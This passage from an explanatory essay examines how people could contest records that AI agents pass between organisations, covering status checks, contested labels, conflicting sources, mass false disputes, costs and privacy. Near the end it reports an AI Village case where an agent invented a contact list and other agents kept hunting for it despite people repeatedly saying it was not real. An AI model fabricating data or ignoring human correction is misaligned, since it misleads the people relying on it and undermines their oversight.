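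A user also has to check a credential's status shortly before relying on it. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, notes that a valid signature and expiry date don't show whether someone has since revoked a credential. It sets a maximum age for each status check according to the risk, so last night's list of revoked credentials might be recent enough for a marketing offer but not for refusing a tenant.

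The register is the best choice for records that pass directly between agents, provided that a common rulebook requires users to consult it and a statute lets people like Ana enforce the rules. A register alone would tell a landlord that Ana had objected, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to consider her objection. Credit bureaus could remain hubs and put the same identifiers on their entries.

### Hard cases

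Suppose a landlord's agent reads that Ana has divorced, changed jobs and moved twice in a year, and infers that she is an "unstable tenant". The facts are all true, so there is no false record to recall. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision. Ana could start a review by showing that she would have been accepted without the label. To overturn the decision, she would have to show that the facts don't support it.

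The dispute office could ask the landlord for evidence that such facts predict missed rent. If the landlord had none, it could keep its opinion but would have to remove the label from the shared database. That would stop the label from spreading without requiring the office to judge how every landlord chooses tenants.

Labels can also rest on a mixture of true and false records. If an applicant was labelled "high risk" because of a false loan and a real eviction, the landlord should work out the label again once the loan is removed, because the two records may have justified it only in combination. *VERA* (2026), a method for withdrawing permissions from AI agents across organisations, keeps a permission if another valid chain of approval still supports it. That rule suits permissions better than labels, because a permission needs only one approval. Applied to the applicant, it might keep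 the label because the eviction remains. *VERA* also warns that simultaneous withdrawals need handling together. If a label rests on two false records and an agent tests each withdrawal separately against the original file, it will find the other record both times and keep the label.

**Two honest sources that disagree.** Ana's former landlord might report that she didn't pay her March rent, while her bank reports that it sent the money. Both could be sincere if a typing error sent the payment to another tenant's account. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal study of retraction, calls a sincere but false statement an "erroneous truth". The statement doesn't become a lie when the facts emerge. The study also defines a "disconfirm" message that a speaker can send to someone who heard the original statement. The former landlord would owe a correction to everyone it had told, without any accusation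 of dishonesty.

The dispute office should look for evidence that neither side wrote, such as the statement for the account that received the money. Three tenant databases may agree only because they repeat the same earlier record, and Lessard and colleagues recommend recording whether matching results share a source in this way. If no evidence settles the question, the office should remove the claim from the shared system. The former landlord could still keep the claim in its own books and sue for the rent.

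A notice sent after a refusal doesn't help people who are never formally refused and may not know that a shared record counted against them. An employer may interview only the applicants an agent ranks highest and never tell the rest why they heard nothing. Users of a shared record could notify everyone they rank low because of it, but they would have to send so many notices that people might stop reading them.

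A better safeguard is to look for the cause behind each successful dispute, as the CFPB ordered Honda to do. Reid and colleagues note that companies can create many agents from one specification, so a single flaw can appear in all of them. If Ana's lender finds that its agent added a joint borrower on the basis of a chat message, it should look for every other account where the agent did the same. One dispute could then help hundreds of people who never filed. Random audits would still be needed to find faults that nobody disputes.

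**A flood of false disputes.** A borrower's agent could dispute every real debt the day before a mortgage application. This would gain little under the 72-hour rule, because the lender can wait three days. Filing again should not restart the clock unless the borrower has new evidence. Attackers could also try to file so many disputes that the dispute office misses its deadlines. A user should therefore be able to rely provisionally on a record after 72 hours if the source has supplied its evidence. This would harm some honest people whose disputes are delayed by the backlog, but without it anyone could make true records unusable by filing enough disputes.

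Suppose agents file 10,000 disputes, of which 500 are valid. Experian reported that its staff spent an average of seven minutes on each dispute they handled. At that rate, staff would need about 1,167 hours to review them all. If software first fetched the contracts, and these clearly showed that 9,000 of the disputes were invalid, staff could review the remaining 1,000 in about 117 hours. People who allege forgery or coercion need a direct route to a human reviewer, because the contract can't settle their claims. Dishonest filers will learn to make the same allegations, which will reduce the time saved.

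### Cost, privacy and delay

At $40 an hour, those 117 hours of review would cost about $4,700, or just over $9 per valid dispute. This estimate excludes software, notices and the work of finding old contracts, which would burden a small lender more than a large one. If the cost is too high, some lenders will stop sharing accurate records. The full set of duties should therefore apply only when a record leads someone to refuse a person, charge them more or restrict what they can do. Charging sources for the disputes they lose would also shift more of the cost to those that make the most mistakes.

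Disputes add to the sensitive data that tracing already creates. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each role its own view of an event, with the views linked by a shared identifier. Ana would see the claim, its basis and who used it. The insurer would see only that the bureau's entry was in dispute, and Daniel would see nothing about her applications. The dispute office needs a fuller record while it runs a recall, but it should delete most of that record once the time for appeals has passed.

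Delay is a fair objection, because companies use agents partly for their speed. Holding an apartment that rents for $1,800 a month costs a landlord about $180 over three days, and may keep another family waiting. The landlord can avoid the delay by deciding without the disputed record. Most records would not be disputed, so they would cause no delay. Reid and colleagues recommend similar pauses before transactions between organisations become final, because neither side can reverse them alone afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more checking it deserves beforehand.

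### How far practice has got

The framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, contains many of the parts of such a system. For organisations that share rules, it recommends common message formats, agreed definitions, logs that each participant signs, and labels showing where data came from. It focuses mainly on interactions between agents rather than on the people they affect. It also lists problems that no single organisation can solve. Agents have no widely trusted issuer of identities, and operators have no agreed way to undo an error that has spread across several systems. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it stopped everyone's agents to contain an error.

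One of its examples shows what can happen when agents have no duty to act on an objection. In 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another then created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from several companies did not prevent the mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

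Shi and DiFranzo's review of 63 documents suggests that documents about AI agents explain what agents can do much better than they explain how anyone can challenge what agents do. The review covered 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical guides and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that describe it clearly |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or a trace of its actions | 37 |
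| A pause before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check | 4 |
| A way to recover from a harmful action | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described how to contest an action, and it covered the design of AI systems in general rather than a particular agent. Another 28 partly covered contesting an action, and 38 partly covered recovery. These partial accounts often mentioned feedback or rollback without explaining who could use it or what it could undo.

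One researcher did the main coding, and the documents were chosen for their technical detail rather than at random. Companies may also have dispute procedures described elsewhere or kept private. The counts therefore can't show how many working agents lack a way to put things right. But a procedure that appears in no public material about an agent is unlikely to help someone like Ana, who has never used the agent and has only a refusal to start from.
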